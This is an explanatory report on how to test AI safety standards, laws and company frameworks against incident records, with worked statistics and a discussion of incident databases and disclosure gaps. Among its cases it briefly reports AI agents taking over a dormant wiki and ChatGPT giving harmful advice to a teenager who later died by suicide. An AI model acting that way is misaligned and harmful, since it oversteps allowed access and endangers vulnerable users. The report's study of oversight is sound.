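# Do AI safety standards predict what AI systems do? How to test written rules against recorded outcomes

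## What safety standards promise and what it means for them to predict outcomes

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written rule about how people should build, test, release or supervise AI systems so that the systems do less harm. Parliaments pass some of these rules as laws. Standards bodies publish others, which companies adopt by choice or because a customer requires it, and several AI companies have written their own. An organisation can fully comply with any of these rules and still release a system that hits a pedestrian or misses a tumour.

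Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power settled the purpose of safety rules well before AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, sets out a version of their vocabulary. Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given setting, and it can differ between a military flight and an airline flight in the same aircraft. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level.

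Under these definitions, "this system is safe" is a statement about frequencies, and anyone with good records can check it. For example, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to one fatal accident for a person who flies every day for about 25,000 years. Most AI standards give no such figure and only imply a prediction, either that systems built under the rule will cause less harm or that a dangerous event will trigger the rule in time. To test the prediction, a researcher compares the rule with outcomes, meaning what systems did in use or in testing. An incident is an outcome in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not.

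### Four kinds of rule

Some standards are process rules, which govern what an organisation does, including who answers for risk, what staff assess before a release and which records they keep. The best known in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the federal agency NIST. It is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage). NIST is now revising it, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Voluntary guidance can still have legal effect. Colorado's first AI law let companies cite the framework in their defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026 (Dhiman, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026).

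ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but an accredited auditor can certify a company against it. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. It covers the organisation's management system, not its products, so a supplier of hospital software could hold one even if nobody had measured how often the software misses a tumour.

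In July 2026 the European standards bodies announced the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act, in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It sets process requirements for quality management. The European Commission has since cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider who implements the standard meets the matching article of the Act. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act's provisions, according to its *General FAQ*. This check compares the standard's text with the Act's and does not show whether providers who follow the standard have fewer incidents.

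A performance limit, by contrast, concerns what the machine itself does. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes for itself on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and since 2023 for up to 130 km/h. In countries that apply it, which do not include the United States, a manufacturer needs type approval, an authority's permission to sell a vehicle design, before it can offer the function. One of the regulation's limits is a reference driver model, a formula that represents a competent and careful human driver. This implies an unusually concrete prediction that an approved car will avoid the crashes such a driver would avoid.

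Reporting triggers oblige someone to tell an authority when certain events occur. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. Another firm, Freshfields, lists the Commission's purposes for this duty as early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust. A trigger therefore implies that the authority will hear of dangerous events, with the further hope that fewer will then occur.

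The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but regulators can enforce each duty only from its application date, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the application dates for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

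Two details of the postponement affect how the Act can be tested. First, a system already on the market before the new dates is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many older systems may therefore stay outside the rules for years. Second, the European Union did not postpone Article 73, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed. On that reading, Article 73 would apply to almost no providers before December 2027.

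The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, take effect on a different schedule. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which an AI company commits itself to stronger safeguards or to holding a model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised frameworks that set such thresholds. Companies still choose the thresholds themselves, though the law now regulates them indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects signatories to have a framework that names,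 among other things, who oversees and who owns each risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signing the code is voluntary and brings no presumption of conformity.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with older risk-management standards. The frameworks had concrete features that the older standards lacked, such as tests that trigger a decision. But they often did not explain why a threshold was set where it was, or how a test result translated into the severity and likelihood of harm. Without a stated likelihood, nobody can check the prediction behind a threshold against what actually happened.

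### Four questions inside "does the standard work?"

People who ask whether a standard works may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that answers one may have no bearing on the others.

A standard's coverage is the share of recorded incidents that fall within its scope. Under the AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list. Dhiman reports that legal scholars object to this because the list is used instead of measuring how likely and how severe the harm is. If serious incidents are concentrated in uses missing from the list, the Act's coverage will be low however well the rest of it works.

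Testing whether a standard's triggers would fire requires prior agreement on which events ought to set them off, and agreement can be hard to reach. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after the company's AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an analysis for a training firm, argues that the event did not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody had died and critical infrastructure kept running. Anyone scoring the trigger must decide whether this report was a success or a false alarm. The code of practice makes that decision a little easier because, as Hennis points out, companies following it are also supposed to take account of near misses, a category absent from the Act.

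To test whether compliant systems fail less often than others, a researcher needs a compliance indicator, an observable sign (such as a certificate or test report) that someone uses to decide whether a requirement is met. Even with a good indicator, the comparison can mislead. Firms that seek certificates may already be more careful than others, or they may build riskier products and want protection from blame if those products fail.

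The last question, whether a rule's numbers match what people observe, arises only for rules that contain numbers. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with faults in control systems, grades systems from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, and each level has a target for how rarely the safety function may fail. In the National Academies' examples, a traffic light might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. A count of actual failures can show that such a target is wrong, but there is no equivalent test for an instruction to "promote a healthy risk culture".

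### The statistical terms, on 100 invented systems

Suppose a rule sorts 100 AI systems into three risk bands before release and requires makers of high-band systems to call in an inspector. The rule also states, for each band, the chance that a system will have an incident within a year. After a year, ten systems have had one incident each. All the figures are invented.

| Band | Systems | Systems with an incident | Observed share | Chance stated in the rule | Total hours of use |
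|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 6 | 30% | 3% | 60,000 |
| Medium | 30 | 3 | 10% | 1% | 30,000 |
| Low | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 10,000 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1% | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of the events a rule is meant to catch that it actually catches. The inspection trigger fired for six of the ten systems that went on to have an incident, so its sensitivity is 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of the cases a rule should ignore in which it fires anyway. The trigger fired for 14 of the 90 systems that had no incident, or 16%. (This differs from the share of alarms that turn out false, which is 14 out of 20, or 70%.) If the makers of medium-band systems had to call an inspector too, sensitivity would rise to 90% and the false alarm rate to 46%. Almost any trigger that is broadened to catch more incidents will also raise more false alarms. Sensitivity therefore means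 little without the false alarm rate, since a rule that fires every time has a sensitivity of 100%.

Ten incidents are also too few to show whether the trigger is poor or very good. For six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true value in at least 95 of 100 repeated studies. Most records of AI incidents have the same problem once a researcher narrows them to a single rule.

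Discrimination is how well a rule ranks systems with bad outcomes above the others. We can measure it by pairing each of the ten systems that had an incident with each of the ninety that did not, and calculating the share of pairs in which the system with the incident is in the higher band, counting ties as half. Here that share is 0.79. Statisticians call it the area under the curve (AUC). A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score 0.5 on average.

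Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, and here the rule fails badly. Its stated chances imply one incident among the 100 systems, and there were ten. Every band is wrong by the same factor of ten. The error leaves discrimination untouched, because the order of the bands is right. The opposite failure is just as possible. A rule that gave every system a 10% chance would match the overall frequency exactly, yet its AUC would be 0.5 and an inspector could do nothing with it. (Calibration has a second, related meaning: adjusting a rule's numbers until they agree with the record. Multiplying every stated chance by ten would calibrate this rule.)

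Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, patients screened or, in this case, hours of use. In the table, high-band systems had six incidents in 60,000 hours, medium-band systems three in 30,000 and low-band systems one in 10,000, so every band had the same rate of one incident per 10,000 hours. The rule's respectable AUC comes entirely from people using the high-band systems more. This hardly matters to an agency with few inspectors, since most of the incidents are still in the high band, but a buyer who takes "low band" to mean a safer design would be mistaken.

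In the same invented example, 60 of the 100 systems hold a certificate of compliance. Six of those had an incident, as did four of the 40 uncertified systems, so the rate was 10% in both groups. The year's records also include 15 incidents in systems outside the rule's scope, so coverage is ten out of 25, or 40%. The trigger picked up six of the ten incidents within scope, a sensitivity of 60%, but only six of all 25.

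### Which test suits which rule

Reporting triggers are the easiest to examine. A researcher can run a retrospective test, applying the rule to past events to see what it would have done, and then calculate its coverage, sensitivity and false alarm rate. Comparing incident counts before and after the rule took effect would be a mistake, at least if the counts come from the reports themselves, because an effective trigger increases the number of reported incidents.

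For a process rule, the third question matters most, because such a rule rarely specifies a triggering event or a number to check. The test compares failures per unit of exposure between organisations that comply and organisations that do not. Its result is only as reliable as the compliance indicator and the adjustment for other differences between the two groups. Coverage is worth checking first, because that takes less work and a process rule that does not cover the systems in the incident record cannot have prevented much.

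Performance limits allow the most exacting test because their numbers can be compared with measured behaviour. For example, researchers can check whether careful people brake as early as the reference driver model does. Crashes per mile among approved cars then show whether meeting the limit goes with safer driving. Any numerical rule can also be compared with a learned model, whose parameters a computer has fitted to data, to see how much more predictive the experts could have made the rule.

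Capability thresholds are the hardest to test against outcomes. The harms they are meant to prevent are rare or have never occurred, so there may be no incidents to count. Researchers can still test discrimination by checking whether models above a threshold give more dangerous help in controlled trials than models below it, and they can collect near misses. They can't test calibration until companies attach likelihoods to their thresholds. If a company adds safeguards after a model crosses a threshold and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

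## Turning a written requirement into a prediction that can fail

Most safety rules are instructions, and an instruction cannot be true or false. "Monitor risks continuously" becomes testable only when someone adds a prediction about what will happen if a company obeys it. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (Wiels, 2014) states the strongest such prediction for aircraft software as a theorem that if software conforms to a standard, then it is correct. A single conforming program with a bug would refute it. Wiels did not expect anyone to be able to prove the theorem, and few standards include a claim nearly that strong. A usable prediction has to be weaker, but still strong enough that some result would contradict it.

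### The procedure

Six decisions turn a clause into such a prediction.

1. Pick one clause and copy its exact wording, with the version of the standard.
2. Write down who must do what, and when.
3. Choose the compliance indicator.
4. Name the outcome that the clause should change, and the exposure over which to count it.
5. State the direction of the change and its size.
6. State the result that would count against the clause, and check that the available data could produce it.

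On the third step, Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, held that assessors should be able to determine objectively whether a standard has been met. This means that two assessors with the same file should reach the same answer.

The tester should date all six answers and post them publicly before opening the data, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Otherwise the tester is too likely to find an effect by chance. A tester who tries three indicators against four outcomes has twelve comparisons to choose from. If the clause does nothing, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

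### A clause with a number in it

An invented rule for automated motorway driving might read, "The system shall fail to brake for a stationary vehicle in its lane in no more than one of every 10,000 encounters." The manufacturer must meet it before sale and after each software update. The compliance indicator is the approval authority's test report. The outcome is a failure to brake on the road, and the exposure is the number of stationary vehicles that approved cars encounter. The rule gives the direction and size of the prediction.

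The last step is to choose the result that would refute the prediction. Over 100,000 encounters, cars exactly at the limit would fail ten times on average, but could easily fail 12 or 13 times by chance. If failures are independent, such cars would fail 16 or more times in about 5% of tests, so 16 is a reasonable cut-off. Cars that fail at twice the allowed rate would reach it 84% of the time. With only 10,000 encounters, the equivalent cut-off is four failures, and those cars would reach it only 14% of the time. A tester with that little data should say in advance that a pass will be almost no evidence that the cars meet the limit.

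The tester still has to decide how to count some cases, such as a car that brakes late and hits the obstacle at 10 km/h, or a broken-down lorry that stands half in the lane. Programmers face similar choices when they turn a traffic rule into code. The tester can settle these cases with a definition, then repeat the count under a different definition to see whether the verdict changes.

### A duty to monitor

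The rule "The organisation shall monitor risks continuously" is also invented, but typical of process rules. If a hospital uses a chatbot that one company built on another company's model, "the organisation" could be the hospital or either company. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 require each organisation to work out its own role. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) blurs those roles, because some firms both develop and provide a system, and others retrain it for new purposes.

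"Monitor" is no clearer, since it could mean tracking where companies have installed a model, how people use the applications built on it, or what harm follows. "Continuously" could mean every second or every quarter. A tester might accept a written plan as the compliance indicator, or a log showing that staff review alerts every day, or a count of keywords in the company's published documents.

Even the direction in which the outcome should change is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation and does not itself reduce risk. If the clause works, the recorded rate should rise, as with reporting triggers, but harm should fall only if somebody acts on what the company finds.

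Imagine 40 companies, each with a million conversations a year:

| Companies | Written plan | Daily review of alerts | Incidents recorded per company | Of these, lasting over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 12 | 1 |
| 20 | Yes | No | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | No | No | 5 | 4 |

One tester measures compliance by whether a company has a written plan, and measures the outcome by counting recorded incidents. The 30 companies with a plan average eight incidents and the other ten average five, so this tester concludes that the clause fails. A colleague measures compliance by whether a company reviews alerts daily, and counts only long-running incidents. The ten companies that review alerts daily average one such incident and the other 30 average four, so the colleague concludes that the clause works. Both chose their measures in advance and did the arithmetic correctly. Registering a prediction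 stops testers from choosing measures to get the result they want, but they can still reach opposite conclusions when a clause is vague about what counts as compliance and which outcome should change.

An outcome that does not depend on how hard a company looks for problems would make the test better. A tester could count only the incidents that outsiders report, or plant harmless faults and time how long staff take to notice them. Either method could still miss harm that builds up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had given him harmful advice, and the conversations contained 1,275 mentions of suicide, spread over months and many chats. A company that checked each chat separately could say that it monitored continuously and still miss the pattern.

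### The unplanned experiment

Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty years earlier. In May 2014 two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, held a workshop on how to find out whether standards for safety-critical software work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway (2015) argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data needed to judge it.

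*The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a workshop paper by Daniels (2014), reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that investigators had ascribed no loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. DO-178B was then the established standard for airborne software, and DO-178C is its successor. Graydon and Holloway did not dispute this record, but they doubted that it proved anything about the standard. Careful developers may both follow standards and build safe software, and several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building safe software without the standards. Nobody had properly measured even the correlation between following the standard and safety, because serious accidents are too rare, standards change from version to version, and some assessors are more lenient than others. The requirements in DO-178C concern things like whether someone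 reviewed the specification and how much of the code the tests exercised, and none of them directly measures what software contributes to safety.

There was also no agreed meaning of a standard that "works". A standard might reduce uncertainty about how software will behave, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Each meaning requires a different outcome at step four. Graydon and Holloway also distinguished safety from correctness, which means that software does what its specification requires.

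That distinction became important after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). The flight-control software did what its requirements specified, and those requirements led it to push the nose down. The crashes therefore contradict a prediction that the aircraft would be safe, but not a prediction that the software would meet its requirements. Someone who had not chosen between these predictions beforehand could pick whichever suited them afterwards.

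Graydon and Holloway set out several study designs. The most direct one compares accidents, or defects found after release, across software built to different standards. That comparison needs records that companies are reluctant to share, and Daniels doubted that the records exist. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, called it infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents.

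Another design tests the techniques in a standard separately, for instance by hiding known defects in code and counting how many the reviewers find, but techniques may work differently in combination. Researchers can also check whether a revised standard fixed the problem that prompted the revision, though they may overlook new problems it created. To obtain company records, Graydon and Holloway suggested using a trusted broker who would anonymise the data. For the experiments, they suggested that employers lend working engineers as volunteers, because students may not be representative.

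It is often easier to test a necessary condition, something that must be true if the standard works. A failure is informative, although a pass proves little. McDermid proposed one such condition, that the stricter levels of a standard should remove more uncertainty than the looser ones. Some evidence already existed in an analysis, cited by Daniels, of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Automated inspection of the code found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A, the strictest, and Level B.

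This is weaker evidence against the standard than it looks, because the two levels are very similar. In DO-178C, Level A has 71 objectives and Level B has 69, while Level D has 26. Comparing A with D would be a fairer test, and Daniels sketched an experiment that would allow it. One team would check an existing open-source program to Level D. Another would check the same program to Level C and then do the extra work for B and A. The researchers would then compare the defects found with the effort spent.

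The most mathematical proposal came from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Assessors mostly examine documents and code, whereas safety targets concern failures in flight. The proposal connects the two through *p*, the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, it fails on any given flight with probability *q*. The chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is then

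*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term stays the same however many flights there are. With *p* at 0.99 and *q* at one in 10,000, the chance of no failure is 99.9% over 1,000 flights and 99% over a million, and it never falls below 99%. On this theory, the purpose of a standard is to justify a high *p*. When a new aircraft type has only flight tests behind it, certifiers need enough confidence for just the first few months and a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, that record supports confidence in the next few months, with more aircraft.

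Researchers can test the value of *p*. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target. Researchers could then compare the answer with how such systems had performed in service. If the certifiers predicted one failure and five of 100 systems failed, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a true rate of one in 100 would produce five or more failures in only about one in 300 samples of that size.

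A decade after the workshop, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Understanding safety engineering practice* that it was still not known whether following IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, leads directly to a safe design. The standard's requirements rest on the committee members' experience and judgement, not on an evaluation of data. The paper offers a method for comparing the safety work people want, the work documents require and the work engineers do. This would help a tester choose a compliance indicator, but it does not measure outcomes. *Safety Cases*, a review of research on structured arguments that a system is safe, also treats as an open question which research methods could produce evidence that these arguments are effective.

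Early safety standards often tied their levels to statistical failure rates, but newer ones have relaxed such expectations, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), which draws on interviews with 18 experts. This change may be realistic, but it leaves testers with fewer numbers to check.

### Should outcomes judge a process standard?

Defenders of process standards object to such tests because the standards are meant to organise careful work, not to forecast failure rates. Rushby and colleagues add that developers of critical software are supposed to have removed the faults before the final checks, and that nobody expects failures in operation, so a standard cannot be judged by whether it reduces the faults found in those checks or the failures in operation.

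NIST's frameworks fit this defence, because NIST openly disavows concrete metrics and outcomes in them. In the law review article *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2025) traces that choice to the agency's failed attempt to set uniform federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s. Choi argues that accepted practice in software varies so widely that a single standard of care may not exist.

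People treat compliance with a standard as evidence of safety, whatever its writers intended. The US aviation regulator accepts conformance with DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software meets its airworthiness rules. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. The EU's presumption of conformity works similarly. Choi quotes another legal scholar, David Thaw, who observed that regulators judge information security by whether firms follow certain practices, not by whether those practices are effective, partly because success is so hard to demonstrate. Graydon and Holloway mention that developers may seek a mark of compliance because people think it adds value, and it would add little if customers didn't take it as a sign of safety.

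That argument is sound for failure rates, but a process standard that promises diligence can still be tested for it, for instance by checking whether teams that follow the standard find more planted faults. A legislature that lets compliance count in court has also made a prediction, which it ought to check. In Ohio, regardless of NIST's disclaimers, that would mean comparing firms that qualify for the legal defence with similar firms that do not, on breaches per customer record held.

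Daniels, who thought DO-178B worked extremely well, had a different reason for wanting evidence. Companies under pressure to cut costs argue that some of the standard's objectives are unnecessary. If nobody knows which objectives prevent accidents, the industry could drop one that does.

### Where general standards fit frontier AI badly

A tester in aviation can find a number in the rules. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. These leave out much of what determines the risk, such as who might attack, whom they might target and what defences are in place,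 so the tester has no figure to copy at step five.

A tester must first choose an outcome to measure, which is hard for general-purpose models. Standards bodies wrote the general AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mainly for narrow systems, and their process begins by stating a system's intended use. For software that reads X-rays, the intended use gives the tester an outcome (missed tumours) and an exposure (patients). A general-purpose model may be a tutor in one conversation and a programmer in the next, so "monitor risks" implies a different prediction in each. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

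Compliance indicators are also less stable. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the result of a safety evaluation, so two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model passed. Some safeguards are also reversible. For example, developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but determined users can often restore it with clever prompts or further training, so a certificate that is accurate on the day of release could be wrong a month later. Many safeguards are so new that testers have no service record from which to estimate the size of their effect.

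Many developers assess marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds compared with a baseline, such as human performance, a competitor's model or the company's own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in absolute risk. Suppose a rule allows each release to be 5% riskier than the last. Ten releases in a row could each add 5% and pass, leaving the tenth 63% riskier than the original model. A rule that compared every release with the same fixed model would reveal the total increase.

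## Assembling the record of outcomes: incident databases, exposure and missing cases

A tester can check a registered prediction only if someone has recorded what happened. Official investigators do this for air crashes, but for AI the tester has to combine public databases, automated news searches and the reports that some companies must file with regulators. Each source has its own rule for which events to include. When that rule changes, the number of recorded incidents can rise or fall even if the systems behave as before.

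### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and human editors decide whether to accept it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to count an event if someone alleges that it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and that an AI system played a part. A tester counting harm therefore has to remove the near misses. The tester also has to decide how to treat disputed claims, because the editors record published allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

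In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described a backlog of "issues", risks that were not counted as incidents because they had not yet led to any event.

The database often has several reports of the same incident. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). A copy from 27 July 2026, used in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), held 1,597 incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

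These totals can still change. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The AI Incident Database also describes its admission criteria as adaptive, with rules added as new cases come up. A tester should therefore save a dated copy of the data before starting and use it for the whole analysis.

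The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories in several languages and uses an AI system to sort them into incidents, hazards and background information. The system classified a story about students using AI through smart glasses to cheat in exams as an incident, because the cheating had taken place. It classified a warning about AI-enabled attacks on banks as a hazard, because the article described no actual attack.

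According to Stanford HAI, the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. This gap doesn't measure how many incidents the database's human editors miss, because the two projects define incidents differently and search different sources. Stanford HAI considers the hand-edited records higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

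Both projects also face the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants, an editor could reasonably record one incident or 5,000. The tester has to choose a counting rule before looking at the data and use the same unit when counting exposure.

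A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to label them by cause, type of risk and severity. The labels may be useful, but the tracker cannot be used to find incidents missing from that database.

### Reports that companies must file

Governments have long collected reports of harm from drugs, medical devices and vehicles. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems passive surveillance, because the agency waits for others to report. The designers of such a system must decide which events count, who must report them, how quickly, and what happens to those who don't.

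In a 2021 order, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, set out which automated-driving crashes companies had to report. A crash qualified only if the automation had been running at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to report almost every such crash involving an automated car, but only the more serious ones involving driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge.

In June 2025 the agency raised the thresholds for reporting crashes. Companies no longer had to report a scrape involving an automated car if they expected the property damage to be $1,000 or less. They could also leave out a driver-assistance crash if a tow was the only thing that had made it reportable. A fall in reports after that date may therefore be due to the new thresholds rather than better driving. A tester can compare the two periods by counting only the kinds of crash that were reportable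 in both, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

The new thresholds did not fix another weakness in the order. Some manufacturers learn of crashes automatically through the car's data connection, while others depend on customers to tell them. A company with better-connected cars may therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are just as safe.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report some incidents, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. To find the reports that concern AI, a tester has to check the devices in them against the agency's separate list of AI-enabled products. Some of the most important failures may still be missing. A radiologist who relied on software that missed a tumour may not learn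 of the mistake for months, and may never connect it with the software.

Gailmard and colleagues advise regulators against requiring reports of everything, because broad or vague duties can discourage reporters or flood the agency with poor reports. They would at first make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. This would give testers a fairly complete record of severe harm and a patchy record of everything else, so the two should be counted separately.

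### Why a count is not a rate

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives four possible reasons why reported AI harms might double in a year: systems fail more often, people report more of the failures, detection improves, or twice as many systems are in use. We can't tell which is right from a list of incidents, because it doesn't include the times when a system worked. AI could have become safer despite the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database, if use grew by more than 55%.

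A tester calculates a rate by dividing the count by the exposure. Santoro considers automated vehicles the one field where this is largely possible, because companies and regulators can count miles driven and vehicles in operation. This slightly overstates what is possible, because NHTSA's order required companies to report crashes but not mileage. Researchers can therefore calculate crash rates only for fleets whose operators publish their miles. For driver assistance, they usually cannot find out how far people drove with the system switched on.

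For some harms, even the unit of exposure is uncertain. The exposure for deepfakes might be the number of fake videos made, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which they could do damage, and nobody keeps a register of any of these. In recruitment, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. But calculating a discrimination rate requires the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers do not have to disclose.

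Hospitals keep better records, but they could count at least three things: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient encounter during which a system was active. The choice can reverse a comparison between hospitals. Two hospitals might each record ten harmful errors. The first has a system that runs constantly in the background and produces a million outputs, and clinicians respond to 20,000 of them. The second hospital's system produces 200,000 outputs, and clinicians respond to 40,000. The first hospital's error rate is then one-fifth of the second's per output, but twice the second's per decision.

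Santoro does not prefer any of the three outright, but notes that hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions directly if their record systems flagged them. That count would best suit a process rule about how clinicians should review AI advice, because they could follow or break the rule at each decision. For a rule about the software's accuracy, the number of outputs would be a better fit.

Even with a correct rate, showing that AI caused the harm requires a comparison with similar patients treated without it. Santoro wants hospitals to break down exposure by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a system that is safe on average could be dangerous for a small group of patients.

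### What companies leave out

Companies often know more about their failures than any journalist does, but they seldom share what they know, for reasons McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database for companies and governments to contribute to, but says that eight years later this has not happened as hoped. A detailed account of how a product hurt someone is useful to engineers, but a court can order the company to give it to the people suing. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which cover some of the same events without describing them as harm.

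Their internal monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses as part of detection, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Chincholikar and Chawla measured one part of the gap between public and corporate records. Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, plus short notices about major events. The researchers tried to trace the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 to listed US companies. They could not do so for most incidents, chiefly because the entry named no identifiable firm, the firm was private, or they could not match it with confidence. The remaining 307 incidents involved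 21 companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half of the incidents.

For each incident, the researchers searched the company's filings over the following 12 months. They had fixed their categories and main calculations in advance.

| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentions only a resulting lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
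| Discusses the same kind of technology or harm in general terms | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

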